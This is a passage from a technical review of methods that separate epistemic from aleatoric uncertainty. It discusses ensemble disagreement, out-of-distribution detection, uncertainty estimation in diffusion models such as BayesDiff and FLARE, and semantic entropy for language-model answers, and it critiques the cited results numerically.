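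The table shows the percentage of steps to a larger training set or network that changed the average disagreement in the expected direction. Monte Carlo dropout produces different predictions from one network by randomly switching off some of its units. Fellaji and colleagues proposed conflictual ensembles as a remedy.

| | Dropout | Ordinary ensemble | Conflictual ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| More data, MNIST | 100 | 100 | 100 |
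| More data, SVHN | 92 | 88 | 97 |
| More data, CIFAR-10 | 77 | 42 | 98 |
| Larger network, MNIST | 0 | 0 | 96 |
| Larger network, SVHN | 0 | 17 | 98 |
| Larger network, CIFAR-10 | 12 | 15 | 100 |

On CIFAR-10, training an ordinary ensemble on more data increased the disagreement among its members more often than not. Fellaji and colleagues prove that, under an exact posterior, mutual information falls on average as independent data are added, and they conclude that poor approximation of the posterior must be the cause. This conclusion is too strong, because the theorem averages over new data that follow the model's own predictions, and real data may not follow them if the model is misspecified. The expectation about network size is also less secure than the one about data, since they prove no comparable result for one network and a particular smaller one.

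Models trained on very little data can agree because they have learned almost nothing. Before training, a classifier may give each of ten classes a probability of about 10%, so ten such classifiers agree almost perfectly. *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* (Fellaji and Pennerath, 2024) reports this pattern in ten convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their disagreement rose with more data up to about a thousand images and fell only after that. In further tests with simpler networks, detection of SVHN images was worse than guessing both for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot.

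*(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (Kirsch, 2024) proposes an explanation for the effect of size. Averaging M independent predictions divides their variance by M, so large ensembles agree with one another even if their members do not. Kirsch trained 24 networks on CIFAR-10, split them into groups, averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between groups. As the groups grew from one network to twelve, disagreement about SVHN images fell sharply and detection slowly got worse. The 24 networks were the same throughout, so grouping them hid their disagreement without adding any knowledge.

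A wide network may do something similar internally by averaging over many units. To test this, Kirsch extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network trained on MNIST. They disagreed nearly as much as ten wide networks trained separately, which suggests that the wide network contained hidden variety. But the entropy of the sub-networks' average prediction was worse at detecting FashionMNIST images than the original network's entropy. Kirsch acknowledges that the collapse could have other explanations.

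A collapse in disagreement doesn't always harm detection, which only needs to rank inputs correctly. In Kirsch's MNIST experiments, wider networks disagreed less about every dataset, yet the AUROC for FashionMNIST rose slightly. A fixed threshold for "too uncertain" could still fail, because one chosen for a narrow network could accept almost every input when applied to a wide one.

### Conflict and ignorance

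Mutual information may also be the wrong measure of epistemic uncertainty. It assigns only 0.28 bits to the earlier coin of unknown bias. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) compares that coin with one that is equally likely to always land heads or always land tails. The second coin gets 1 bit, the maximum, although we know much more about it. The paper concludes that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

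The scores make sense for choosing which data to collect, because one toss reveals everything about the second coin and only a little about the first. But a low score means that we would learn little from the next observation, either because we already know a lot or because we would need many more observations to learn much.

When Wimmer and colleagues shrank CIFAR-10 images to as little as 3 by 3 pixels before training, accuracy fell sharply, but the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty by this measure stayed low and nearly constant. They had expected it to rise somewhat because the boundaries between classes become harder to learn, although most of the added uncertainty may be aleatoric, since the detail is gone.

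If a method properly separated aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, an image could score high on one and low on the other. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested this on ImageNet with twelve methods that produce a distribution over predictions. For all twelve, the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also scarcer in ImageNet, but they estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

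Mucsányi and colleagues also tested which scores best detected ImageNet photographs with added corruptions such as noise and blur. For a given ensemble or posterior, scores based on disagreement were often not the best. Mukhoti and colleagues' feature-density method, which had roughly matched an ensemble on CIFAR-10, came last with an AUROC of 67.5%. A related method that measures distance in feature space came first, but it had been tuned on corruptions of the same strength, and it lost its lead when Mucsányi and colleagues made the corruptions stronger.

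### What a detection benchmark can show

Most of the evidence that disagreement measures ignorance comes from detecting unfamiliar datasets, but the density can be uncertain at a familiar input and well determined at a novel one. In the earlier example with four measurements in a narrow interval, a new measurement from that interval is not novel, yet we know the density there only to within about 50%. If instead a correctly specified model had seen unlimited photographs of animals and vehicles, and its posterior had settled on the true density, models sampled from that posterior would agree about every image, including house numbers. Disagreement would correctly show that no uncertainty about the distribution of photographs remained, but its AUROC for detecting house numbers would be 50%.

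Classifiers have a similar problem. Li and colleagues trained one on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect dogs by their distance from them in feature space. The AUROC was 53.7%, because the network had not learned features that separate dogs from cats. Several such classifiers could all confidently call a dog a cat. Li and colleagues conclude that neither ensembles nor Bayesian methods solve the problem.

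Success on a benchmark also depends on which datasets the researchers pair. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, prove that no method can learn to detect every possible kind of unfamiliar data from familiar examples alone, even if the two kinds never overlap and however many examples it uses. A finite sample always leaves gaps, and unfamiliar data could lie in them. Detection becomes learnable under extra assumptions, such as a minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. They suggest that methods may do well in practice because the usual benchmarks have such properties. If so, a high AUROC for distinguishing photographs from house numbers is weak evidence that a method will work on harder pairs.

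A more direct test would be to add data and see whether disagreement falls. *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022) states that uncertainty about an image should decrease if the training set contains more images like it. One could train an ensemble on photographs, measure its disagreement about house numbers, add other house numbers to the training set, retrain and measure again. Disagreement about house numbers should fall by more than disagreement about images that are still unfamiliar. Swapping the training and test datasets is a crude version of this test. Glazunov and Zarras's autoencoders passed that version with SGHMC and failed it with SWAG.

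Even this test would not catch a shared error. If we add 100 measurements at 0 to the 100 at −1 and +1, the variance of the log-likelihood at 0 falls from 0.00005 to 0.0000125, a larger factor than at the clusters. The bell-curve model therefore passes, although its density at 0 was badly wrong before we added them. A fall in disagreement shows that the measure responds to data, but we still need to check whether the disagreement was high enough before the new data.

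### Making the members differ

One way to address these problems is to build more varied ensembles. In a conflictual ensemble, each member slightly favours a different class, as if every 20 real training examples came with one fake example of that class. When there is little data, these biases keep the members' predictions different, which fills the hole in epistemic uncertainty. In Fellaji and colleagues' tests, the method met both expectations almost everywhere without reducing accuracy. Its effect on detection was smaller. Averaged over all network and dataset sizes, the AUROC rose from 69.1% to 74.2% for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 but fell from 88.3% to 86.2% for those trained on MNIST.

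However, the added disagreement is partly artificial. The number of fake examples grows with the number of real ones, so more data doesn't remove the bias. With unlimited data, a member that favours class c would give an image of another class a probability of 1/1.05, or about 95%, for its true class and about 5% for c. Ten such members would still have a mutual information of about 0.1 nats, even though they had learned everything about the labels. Penalties in evidential networks have the same flaw.

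Mixing different families of models can expose a shared error, provided that one family is close to the truth. For the two narrow clusters, the log density at 0 is about −49 under a mixture of two bell curves and −0.9 under the single curve, so an ensemble containing both would disagree strongly there. But after 100 measurements, the mixture fits better by about 160 nats, so a posterior would give the single curve almost no weight. As under Bishop's rule, 0 would then count as unusual because the density there is low, not because plausible models disagree.

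Randomised priors are meant to keep the members of an ensemble different where there are no data. Each member is the sum of two networks, one with fixed random weights and one trained so that the sum fits the data. Near the training examples, the trained network has to compensate for the fixed one. Elsewhere it does not have to, so the members may keep their initial differences. This addresses the case where untrained models all agree, but it cannot create variety that the family of functions rules out. If every member is a straight line through the origin, one precise measurement fixes the slope of every sum, and the members agree everywhere despite their random parts.

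The remaining option is to choose the prior over functions deliberately. D'Angelo and Henning point out that networks with cosine activations, or with units that respond only near a particular input, can have kernels similar to the RBF kernel, which gives uncertainty that rises again away from the data. One can also fit a prior over weights to produce functions that behave as desired, but current methods can enforce that behaviour only on a chosen set of inputs, which may not include the unfamiliar ones. D'Angelo and Henning also expect a trade-off between detecting unfamiliar inputs and generalising. Prior knowledge helps a network extrapolate by making the plausible functions agree beyond the training data, which removes the disagreement a detector needs.

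## How is ignorance separated from sampling noise in diffusion models?

A diffusion model turns random noise into an image, so two runs of the same trained model give different images. Even a model that had learned the true distribution perfectly would vary in this way, because its samples have to be as diverse as the data. Variation between runs therefore does not by itself show what the model does not know.

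For the bell curve with known variance 1 and unknown mean μ, samples from the fitted model have variance 1 whether it was fitted to five measurements or 500. Across the plausible models, μ has variance 1/n, where n is the number of measurements. If we first pick a plausible μ and then draw a sample, the total variance is 1 + 1/n. Repeated sampling from one fitted model reveals only the variance of 1, which is aleatoric. The 1/n is epistemic, and it falls from 0.2 after five measurements to 0.002 after 500.

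### Ten crack forecasts from one model

In *Uncertainty-Aware Crack Growth Forecasting via Conditional Denoising Diffusion Models for Phase-Field Fracture*, Koda and Mallikarjunaiah (2026) trained a diffusion model to predict the next frame in simulations of cracks spreading through a brittle solid. They ran it ten times on the same input, each time from different starting noise, and used the standard deviation of the ten predictions at each pixel as an uncertainty map. They liken this to an ensemble that needs only one trained model.

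In four test cases where the mechanics determined the crack's path, no pixel had a standard deviation above 0.01, on a scale where 0 is intact and 1 is fully broken. In a fifth, where a crack could fork, 31 of the 16,384 pixels exceeded 0.01, with a maximum of 0.222. The map also helps find errors. Of 200 test frames, 23 contained a clear error, and the 20 frames with the highest peak uncertainty included 18 of them. Koda and Mallikarjunaiah call this an 18-fold improvement because a random selection of 20 frames happened to include only one. A random selection would include 2.3 on average, so the improvement is closer to eightfold.

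None of this shows that the map measures ignorance. If a crack is equally likely to go left or right, a perfect model sends half its samples each way. Its standard deviation is high at the fork and a single forecast is wrong half the time, but more training data would not help. A model that has never seen a certain kind of crack might make the same wrong forecast from every starting noise, and the map would then show almost no uncertainty. The spread was also too narrow on the cracks, even as a description of the possible outcomes. The true value lay within one standard deviation of the mean for 52.2% of crack pixels, compared with 68.3% for a well-calibrated bell curve. This rose to 60.0% with 50 samples.

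### One denoising step

To separate the two kinds of variation, we have to look inside the sampler. The original sampler for diffusion models, DDPM, works down from pure noise, x_T, to a finished image, x₀, by repeating the update

x_{t−1} = a_t · x_t − b_t · ε(x_t, t, θ) + η_t

Here ε is the denoiser, a network with parameters θ that predicts the noise in x_t. The constants a_t and b_t come from a fixed schedule, and η_t is fresh random noise with variance β̃_t in every coordinate. Gupta and colleagues apply the law of total covariance, which splits the covariance of x_{t−1} into an average within models and a covariance between models:

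Cov(x_{t−1} | x_t) = E_θ[Cov(x_{t−1} | x_t, θ)] + Cov_θ(E[x_{t−1} | x_t, θ])

For a single model, the only randomness in the step is η_t, so the first term is β̃_t times the identity matrix. It is the same for every image and does not depend on the training data. In the second term, only the denoiser's prediction changes with θ, which gives

Cov(x_{t−1} | x_t) = β̃_t · I + b_t² · Cov_θ(ε(x_t, t, θ))

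The first term is the sampler's noise, which is not quite the same as the randomness of the data. DDIM, a later sampler, adds no noise after the start, so its first term is zero at every step, but its images still vary because the starting noise, x_T, varies. Isolating parameter uncertainty in a finished image therefore requires fixing all the noise, including x_T, and varying only θ. In the bell-curve example, raising μ by 0.1 then raises every finished sample by 0.1, so each sample's variance equals that of μ, which is exactly 1/n.

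Fixing the noise would be risky with generative adversarial networks, since two of them can produce the same distribution while turning the same noise into different images. Diffusion models largely avoid this problem because the true distribution determines the ideal denoiser. Two models that had both learned this denoiser perfectly would turn the same noise into the same image.

Even so, samples from one starting noise can differ widely between models whose distributions are nearly the same. Suppose half the data lie near −1 and half near +1. In one dimension, a deterministic sampler keeps starting points in order and sends the lower half to −1. After 10,000 measurements, the share near −1 varies across the plausible models by about half a percentage point either way. The dividing line between starting points therefore differs slightly from model to model, and about 1% of starting points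 end at −1 under some models and at +1 under others.

### The Laplace approximation

Most methods for varying θ in a large diffusion model start from the Laplace approximation, because it works on a model that someone has already trained. As before, it replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters θ̂, with covariance

Σ = (H + γI)⁻¹

where H is the curvature of the training loss and γ is the damping constant. For a denoiser trained with squared error, researchers usually approximate H by

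H ≈ Σᵢ JᵢᵀJᵢ, summed over the training examples

The Jacobian Jᵢ contains the rate at which each denoiser output changes with each parameter on example i. Parameter directions that strongly affect the outputs on the training data have large curvature and small posterior variance.

One of the image models in these experiments, U-ViT, has about 500 million parameters. Its full matrix H would take up about a million terabytes. The last-layer version treats everything before the final layer as known. If φ is the vector of features that enters the final layer, output k is a weighted sum of those features, and a Gaussian over the weights gives a Gaussian over the output. With a further simplification that ignores correlations between weights, the variance is

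Var(ε_k) = Σᵢ φᵢ² · s_ki

where s_ki is the posterior variance of the weight from feature i to output k. U-ViT's last layer has about 18,000 parameters, so this is cheap. But it describes uncertainty only about how to combine the features and not about the features themselves. If an unfamiliar input produces features close to zero, the variance is also close to zero.

### BayesDiff's variance for every pixel

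Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *BayesDiff*, combine the last-layer approximation with a rule for carrying variance from one denoising step to the next. For DDIM, with schedule constants c and d, the rule for each pixel is

Var(x_{t−1}) = c² · Var(x_t) + 2cd · Cov(x_t, ε_t) + d² · Var(ε_t)

The last-layer approximation gives Var(ε_t). To estimate the covariance, the method draws about ten versions of x_t from its estimated distribution and runs the denoiser on each. Doing this at every step would multiply the computation needed for sampling by more than ten, so the method usually updates the variance only every few steps, which keeps the total time within twice that of ordinary sampling.

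The result is a map of the variance across the finished image. On faces, the variance is highest around the eyes, nose and mouth, and in pictures from the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion it is highest along the outlines of objects. Summing the map gives one score per image. To test this score, Kou and colleagues generated 60,000 images and kept the 50,000 with the lowest scores. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) to real images, where lower is better, fell modestly in all four of their experiments, from 7.24 to 6.81 in the best case and from 8.68 to 8.48 in another. The images with high scores mostly had cluttered backgrounds.

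BayesDiff draws new last-layer weights at every step, so a series of slightly different models generates each image. This treats parameter error as noise that is independent at each step, but a trained model has one set of weights, so any error in them is the same at every step.

### Running several models from the same noise

Jazbec and colleagues, in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models*, use the same last-layer posterior but draw each set of weights once and keep it for a complete run. They generate an image with the original model, draw five sets of weights, and run each from the same starting noise. They then convert all the images to feature vectors with CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with captions. The score is the entropy of a Gaussian fitted to these vectors:

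u(z) = ½ · Σⱼ log(2πe · (vⱼ + σ²))

where z is the starting noise, vⱼ is the variance of feature j across the images, and σ is a small constant. Each image gets one score.

In the main test, two models trained on ImageNet each generated 12,000 images, of which 10,000 were kept. Precision is the percentage of generated images that resemble real ones, and recall is the percentage of real images that resemble generated ones.

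| Rule for keeping images | FID, ADM | FID, U-ViT | Precision, U-ViT | Recall, U-ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 11.31 | 9.46 | 60.9 | 73.8 |
| Highest likelihood | 11.86 | – | – | – |
| Lowest BayesDiff score | 11.20 | 9.16 | 61.8 | 73.7 |
| Lowest sensitivity to added noise | 11.39 | 9.20 | 61.8 | 73.5 |
| Lowest disagreement in CLIP features | 10.14 | 7.89 | 64.1 | 71.9 |
| Highest realism score | 9.76 | 8.24 | 70.3 | 69.1 |

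Keeping the images with the highest likelihood gave a worse FID than keeping a random selection. Likelihood was higher for simple images with clean backgrounds, as it also is when the images come from an unfamiliar dataset. Sensitivity to added noise, proposed as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, did no better than BayesDiff.

When Jazbec and colleagues measured disagreement between pixels instead of CLIP features, the score again mostly reflected how busy the background was. Many small details can shift slightly between models without changing what the picture shows, so pixel disagreement can have the same bias towards simple images as likelihood. Raya's autoencoders also showed this bias. CLIP reduces it but ties the method to natural images, and there is no obvious substitute for molecules or medical signals.

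The realism score measures how close an image's features are to those of real images. It involves no parameter uncertainty, yet it beats the disagreement score on FID for ADM and by a wide margin on precision for U-ViT. The two scores are only weakly correlated, and combining them gave a FID of 7.60 for U-ViT, better than either alone. This suggests that disagreement adds something, but it is less clear whether it adds information about ignorance, because any score that identifies bad pictures would do well on the test. The posterior also covers only about 14,000 of ADM's 421 million parameters.

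The five extra images need 250 runs of the denoiser, on top of the 50 for the original. Jazbec and colleagues also tried a single extra image with 25 steps, which is one-tenth of the extra computation. This kept most of the improvement, with an FID of 10.36 for ADM.

### FLARE

Gupta and colleagues designed FLARE (Fisher–Laplace Randomized Estimator) to avoid both the extra images and the restriction to the last layer. It follows a single run of the trained model and calculates how far small changes in the parameters would have shifted that run.

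If J_t is the denoiser's Jacobian at the current state, a small change in θ changes the prediction by about J_t(θ − θ̂). The epistemic part of one step is then

b_t² · J_t Σ J_tᵀ

This has the same form as the gradient estimate of disagreement about a log-likelihood, with the denoiser's output in place of the log-likelihood. FLARE starts with zero covariance at x_T, because the noise is fixed, and adds up the contributions:

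C_{t−1} = a_t² · C_t + b_t² · J_t Σ J_tᵀ

The injected noise β̃_t does not appear. At the end, the diagonal of C₀ gives a variance for each coordinate of the sample, and the sum of these variances gives one score for the whole sample.

To make Σ manageable, FLARE computes the curvature and the Jacobian for only a random subset of parameters drawn from all layers. Holding the other parameters fixed can only lower the estimated variance, whichever subset is used. Choosing the subset at random is meant to include some sensitivity from every layer. Gupta and colleagues prove that the relative error shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the subset's size, but their proof requires the subset to have at least as many parameters as there are output values in the whole training set. The guarantee therefore does not cover one of their experiments, which has 640,000 outputs (8,000 sequences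 of 80 values) and a network with only 72,496 parameters.

The paper also defines the curvature inconsistently. One formula averages it over the training examples, which would give a posterior that never narrows as data accumulate, while another sums it, as the Laplace approximation requires. The two differ by a nearly constant factor, so the choice hardly affects the ranking of samples from one model, but it would matter when checking whether more data had reduced the uncertainty.

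### Nine clusters and three kinds of wave

The first test used two-dimensional points in nine round clusters on a three-by-three grid. Neighbouring clusters were 1 unit apart and each had a standard deviation of 0.05, so real data almost never fell between them. A diffusion model trained on 6,000 points per cluster still generated some points in the gaps. BayesDiff gave these points low uncertainty, and a last-layer version of FLARE gave them even lower uncertainty. FLARE with a random subset gave them high uncertainty, so a fixed threshold removed them. Gupta and colleagues show this result in a figure and report no detection rate.

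They do give numbers for three sets of synthetic time series: sine waves of either sign, "chirps" whose frequency rises over time, and damped waves, which fade out. They kept the lowest-scoring half of the generated series (the lowest quarter for chirps) and trained a classifier to tell these from real series. Gap closure measures how far filtering moves the classifier's accuracy towards 50%. For example, if accuracy falls from 70% to 55%, the gap closure is 75%. The table also shows the classifier's AUROC after filtering, which should be close to 50%.

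| Data | Method | Gap closure (%) | Classifier's AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sines | BayesDiff | 13.4 | 61.5 |
| Sines | Last layer | 47.2 | 58.1 |
| Sines | FLARE | 93.1 | 50.0 |
| Chirps | BayesDiff | 41.7 | 66.2 |
| Chirps | Last layer | 59.1 | 58.9 |
| Chirps | FLARE | 74.3 | 53.5 |
| Damped waves | BayesDiff | 10.4 | 68.6 |
| Damped waves | Last layer | −18.8 | 77.5 |
| Damped waves | FLARE | 85.0 | 50.9 |

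FLARE performs best on all three sets. (The paper's text gives 76.2% for damped waves instead of 85.0%.) The chirps are the best evidence for spreading the subset across layers, since FLARE used 4,412 parameters there, fewer than the 10,320 in the last layer.

Gupta and colleagues draw two criticisms from these results, the first being that BayesDiff mixes the sampler's noise with the model's ignorance. Its rule for DDPM does add the injected noise at every step, but the amount is the same for every sample, so by itself it would raise all the scores equally and leave their order unchanged. The rules for DDIM and DPM-Solver, the samplers Kou and colleagues used in their main experiments, add no noise. When Gupta and colleagues repeated the nine-cluster test with DDIM, BayesDiff still failed to flag the points in the gaps. Something else must explain most of that failure, perhaps the last-layer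 posterior or the fresh weights at each step.

Their second criticism is that last-layer methods discard the uncertainty in earlier layers. This is true by construction, and the damped waves show that it can do real harm. They describe the last-layer results as often negative or marginal, but in their own table the last layer beats BayesDiff on two of the three sets. Their last-layer baseline also uses FLARE's recursion. Unlike the method of Jazbec and colleagues, it does not rerun the sampler or compare images in a feature space, so its results are weak evidence about that method.

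### What the recursion leaves out

FLARE's recursion treats the shift in x_t and the error in the next prediction as uncorrelated, although both come from the same wrong parameters. It also leaves out how the denoiser responds to a shifted x_t. Since a_t is greater than 1, the recursion magnifies early shifts, whereas a good denoiser partly corrects them.

The bell curve shows how much this can matter, because its ideal denoiser has a simple formula. With the noise fixed, the exact epistemic variance of a finished sample is 1/n. If β_t is the variance of the noise that the forward process adds at step t, FLARE's recursion gives

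(β₁² + β₂² + … + β_T²) / n

The estimate changes with the schedule, although it should not. For a common schedule in which β_t rises evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps, the sum is 0.13, so the estimate is less than a seventh of the correct value. For the usual cosine schedule, the kind that Gupta and colleagues used, the sum is about 2.9, so the estimate is almost three times the correct value.

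Gupta and colleagues measured the covariance they drop. In 80 runs on sines and 80 on chirps, including it changed the score by less than 0.03%. In the bell-curve example, by contrast, the dropped term is about 200 times the one they keep at a step where β_t is 0.01. A network with thousands of parameters may behave differently, because its errors at successive steps can point in different directions and partly cancel. But the paper's theoretical bound allows the dropped term to be as large as the kept one, so the result may not hold for other models. Even if the size of FLARE's scores means little, they may still rank samples well, as they did in the tests.

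It is also unclear how much computation large images would need. An exact score requires solving a system of equations for every output number at every step, or about 2.5 million systems for a colour image of 128 by 128 pixels and 50 steps. Gupta and colleagues instead use a low-rank approximation of the posterior, which needs a fixed number of derivative calculations per step, but they have not tried it on images.

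### Ensembles and hypernetworks

The remaining approach is to train many models, or something that can produce them. Berry, Brando and Meger (2024), in *Shedding Light on Large Generative Networks*, built an efficient ensemble of diffusion models that generate an ImageNet picture from a given class. They measure disagreement with a pairwise-distance estimator. For M members with equal weight, such an estimator has the form

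I ≈ −(1/M) · Σᵢ log[(1/M) · Σⱼ exp(−D(pᵢ, pⱼ))]

where D is a distance between the distributions that members i and j predict. If all the members agree, every distance is 0 and so is I. If they are all far apart, I approaches log M. The formula approximates the epistemic part of the usual entropy-based division of uncertainty, and it avoids computing the entropy of a mixture, which has no simple formula.

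The resulting signal applies to a class or prompt rather than to a particular image. It could show that a model has high epistemic uncertainty about a rare bird, but not which of twenty pictures of the bird is the bad one. Berry and colleagues also map the disagreement pixel by pixel. Jazbec and colleagues can average their image scores over all the images of a class to get a score for the whole class.

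Chan, Molina and Metzler (2024), in *Estimating Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty with a Single Model*, train a hypernetwork, which is a network that outputs the weights of another network. Each random input produces a different diffusion model, so one training run replaces the many needed for an ensemble. They apply the method to weather forecasting and to reconstructing images from CT scans, and report better predictions than Monte Carlo dropout and a Bayesian neural network.

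The law of total covariance can be applied to finished images if each set of weights generates several. The average variance within a model is the aleatoric part, and the variance of the models' mean images is the epistemic part. The mean of a few images is itself noisy, which inflates the epistemic estimate. In the bell-curve example with 500 measurements, the true epistemic variance is 0.002. If each model contributes ten samples with independent noise, sampling adds 0.1 to the variance of their means, fifty times the true value. Using the same ten starting noises for every model would remove this error.

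Chan and colleagues acknowledge that hypernetworks also become impractical for large models, because the output layer must produce every weight of the main network. U-ViT has 500 million weights, so if the output layer took input from 100 hidden units, that layer alone would have 50 billion parameters.

| Method | What gets a score | Source of the plausible models | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kou and colleagues | Each pixel, or the image by summing | Last-layer Laplace, new weights at every step | Up to twice the sampling time |
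| Jazbec and colleagues | Each image | Last-layer Laplace, one set of weights per run | 25 to 250 extra runs of the denoiser |
| Gupta and colleagues | Each sample or coordinate | Laplace over a random subset of parameters | Derivatives at every denoising step |
| Berry and colleagues | Each class or prompt, with pixel maps | Ensemble | Retraining parts of the model and running every member |
| Chan and colleagues | Each pixel | Hypernetwork | Training the hypernetwork and sampling repeatedly |

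### Learning a distribution over the noise

An ordinary denoiser predicts only the average of the noise that could be in x_t. In *Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models*, Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues (2025) train a single network to predict the noise's whole distribution, as a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians, using a proper scoring rule as the loss. They aim to improve predictions in tasks such as weather forecasting and depth estimation, particularly when the sampler takes only 20 to 50 steps and the usual assumptions about each step no longer hold. Each sampling step has a direct formula.

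The distribution learned by Kneissl and colleagues' method mostly reflects uncertainty that would remain even for a perfect model, though they describe the result as principled epistemic uncertainty estimation. Many combinations of clean data and noise can produce the same x_t, so x_t alone doesn't determine the noise. In the bell-curve example, when data and noise contribute equally to x_t, the noise has a variance of 0.5 given x_t. A correctly trained network would output 0.5 after either five or 500 measurements. In the one-step covariance, the method replaces the fixed noise term with a learned one and omits the term for parameter uncertainty. This agrees with the theorems of Bengs and colleagues on losses computed from single outcomes.

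Wan, Qu and Liu (2026), in *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation*, use Monte Carlo dropout to estimate the denoiser's uncertainty separately from the noise injected during sampling. They argue that this uncertainty adds to the injected noise at every step, so that the finished molecules are too spread out. Small errors in an atom's position can make a molecule chemically impossible. Their correction to the sampler compensates for the extra variance without retraining, and they report better molecules with several existing models.

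Wan and colleagues' explanation is less well supported than their result. Parameter uncertainty widens the distribution of samples across many plausible models, but sampling from one trained model uses only one set of weights. Errors in those weights may shift the molecules in a consistent direction without spreading them out. Errors that change erratically from one state to the next could still act like added noise, which may be why the correction helps. Wan and colleagues also count noise in the training data as epistemic, so they correct for more than ignorance of the parameters.

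## What do a language model's probabilities say about what it knows?

A language model can compute the exact probability of any answer it might give, and researchers have tried to use these probabilities to detect when the model doesn't know the answer. Their methods work fairly well on questions with one right answer, but Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) found in *The Illusion of Certainty* that the methods do little better than guessing on questions with several right answers.

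### Two questions with the same probabilities

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As in other autoregressive models, the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so long answers get low probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a ten-token answer has a probability of about 0.11 and a twenty-token answer about 0.012. Researchers often use the average log-probability per token to remove the effect of length. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) also do this in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, but concede that it has little theoretical justification.

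Length is not the only problem, as two questions from Tomov and colleagues show. "Which hormone do I lack if I have type 1 diabetes?" has one right answer, insulin. "Which medication should I take for type 2 diabetes?" has several. Suppose a model gives both questions the same spread of probabilities, after adding up all the wordings of each answer:

| Hormone | Medication | Probability |
|---|---|---|
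| Insulin | Metformin | 0.5 |
| Cortisol | Sulfonylureas | 0.3 |
| Dopamine | DPP-4 inhibitors | 0.2 |

Suppose also that doctors recommend the three drugs in exactly these proportions. The model then has nothing left to learn about which drug a doctor would name, but it is very uncertain about the hormone. If it also splits each answer's probability among several wordings, a sentence naming insulin might have a probability of only 0.1. A sentence may therefore have a low probability because of alternative wordings, other right answers or ignorance.

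### Grouping answers by meaning

Semantic entropy, the method of Farquhar and colleagues, removes the variation in wording. They first sample ten answers to a question from one model, changing only the random seed. They then put two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question, a judgement they leave to another language model, GPT-3.5. Finally, they add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals to sum to 1, and compute

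SE(x) = −Σ P(c | x) · log P(c | x), summed over the groups c

If the token probabilities are unavailable, the fraction of samples in each group works about as well.

Suppose the ten answers to the hormone question are all worded differently, and five name insulin, three cortisol and two dopamine. Counting every wording as a separate answer gives an entropy of log 10, or 2.30 nats. Grouping the answers by hormone reduces it to 1.03. If all ten had named insulin in different words, the ungrouped entropy would still be 2.30, but the semantic entropy would be 0.

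Farquhar and colleagues tested how well such scores detect wrong answers. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 79.0%, compared with 69.1% for entropy without grouping. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave 69.8%, and a classifier trained on the model's internal state gave 68.7%.

The method can group answers incorrectly. When a model sometimes gave the full launch date of a television service and sometimes only the year, the method counted these as different answers and marked the model as uncertain. More fundamentally, a model that always gives the same wrong answer has a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed.

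The medication question also has a semantic entropy of 1.03 nats, although the model is not ignorant about it. Farquhar and colleagues say that they do not distinguish aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, but they worked around the problem in one experiment, which looked for false claims in 21 biographies written by GPT-4. A resampled sentence might have described the person's family one time and profession the next, and both could be true. So they split the biographies into 150 claims and had a language model write questions to which each claim would be the answer. This removed most of the variety of right answers before they computed entropy.

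### Why several right answers break the method

Tomov and colleagues define epistemic uncertainty as the divergence between the true distribution of answers and the model's distribution, p. As in Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem's equation for images, the average log loss is this divergence plus the entropy of the true distribution, which is the aleatoric part. When only one answer is right, that entropy is zero and the divergence is −log p(right answer). High entropy in the model's distribution is then a reliable warning, because no answer has a high probability, including the right one. For the hormone question, no answer has a probability above 0.5, so the divergence is at least 0.69 nats whichever answer is right. Low entropy is less conclusive because a model can be confident and wrong, although a model that is accurate on average can't make such errors often.

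These bounds no longer hold when several answers may be right. Suppose a model gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The true distribution could be identical to the model's, making the divergence 0, or the answer the model rates least likely could be the only right one, making the divergence 1.61. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any prediction over K answers, the divergence could be as low as 0 but could also be log K or more. No score computed from the model's answer probabilities alone, including semantic entropy, can tell these cases apart.

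They extend the objection to ensembles with an example in which each member is certain of a different answer. If the true distribution is uniform, the members' average matches it exactly, so the divergence is 0 while disagreement is at its maximum. This example depends on judging an ensemble only by its average. Every member is completely wrong about the true proportions and the errors happen to cancel, so disagreement would be a sensible reason to distrust such an ensemble.

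Tomov and colleagues tested the scores on real questions, estimating the true distributions from how often each answer appears with the question's keywords in Wikipedia. For "What is the name of one princess in Frozen?", they counted 188 mentions for Elsa and 91 for Anna, which gives probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. They did this for 2,553 questions from the AmbigQA dataset and 468 from MAQA. They took questions with one right answer from TriviaQA. The table shows the percentage of question pairs that each score ranked correctly by the model's divergence from the truth. The ranges cover six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters.

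| Score | TriviaQA | AmbigQA | MAQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 69–79 | 56–64 | 49–56 |
| Semantic entropy | 73–91 | 57–67 | 52–59 |
| Repeated prompting | 69–90 | 56–66 | 53–60 |
| Small network reading the model's internal state | 69–80 | 61–62 | 56–64 |
| Disagreement among three models | 85–87 | 58–60 | 50–51 |

Every score performed much worse when several answers could be right. On the most ambiguous questions, higher uncertainty even went with smaller errors for many of the scores.

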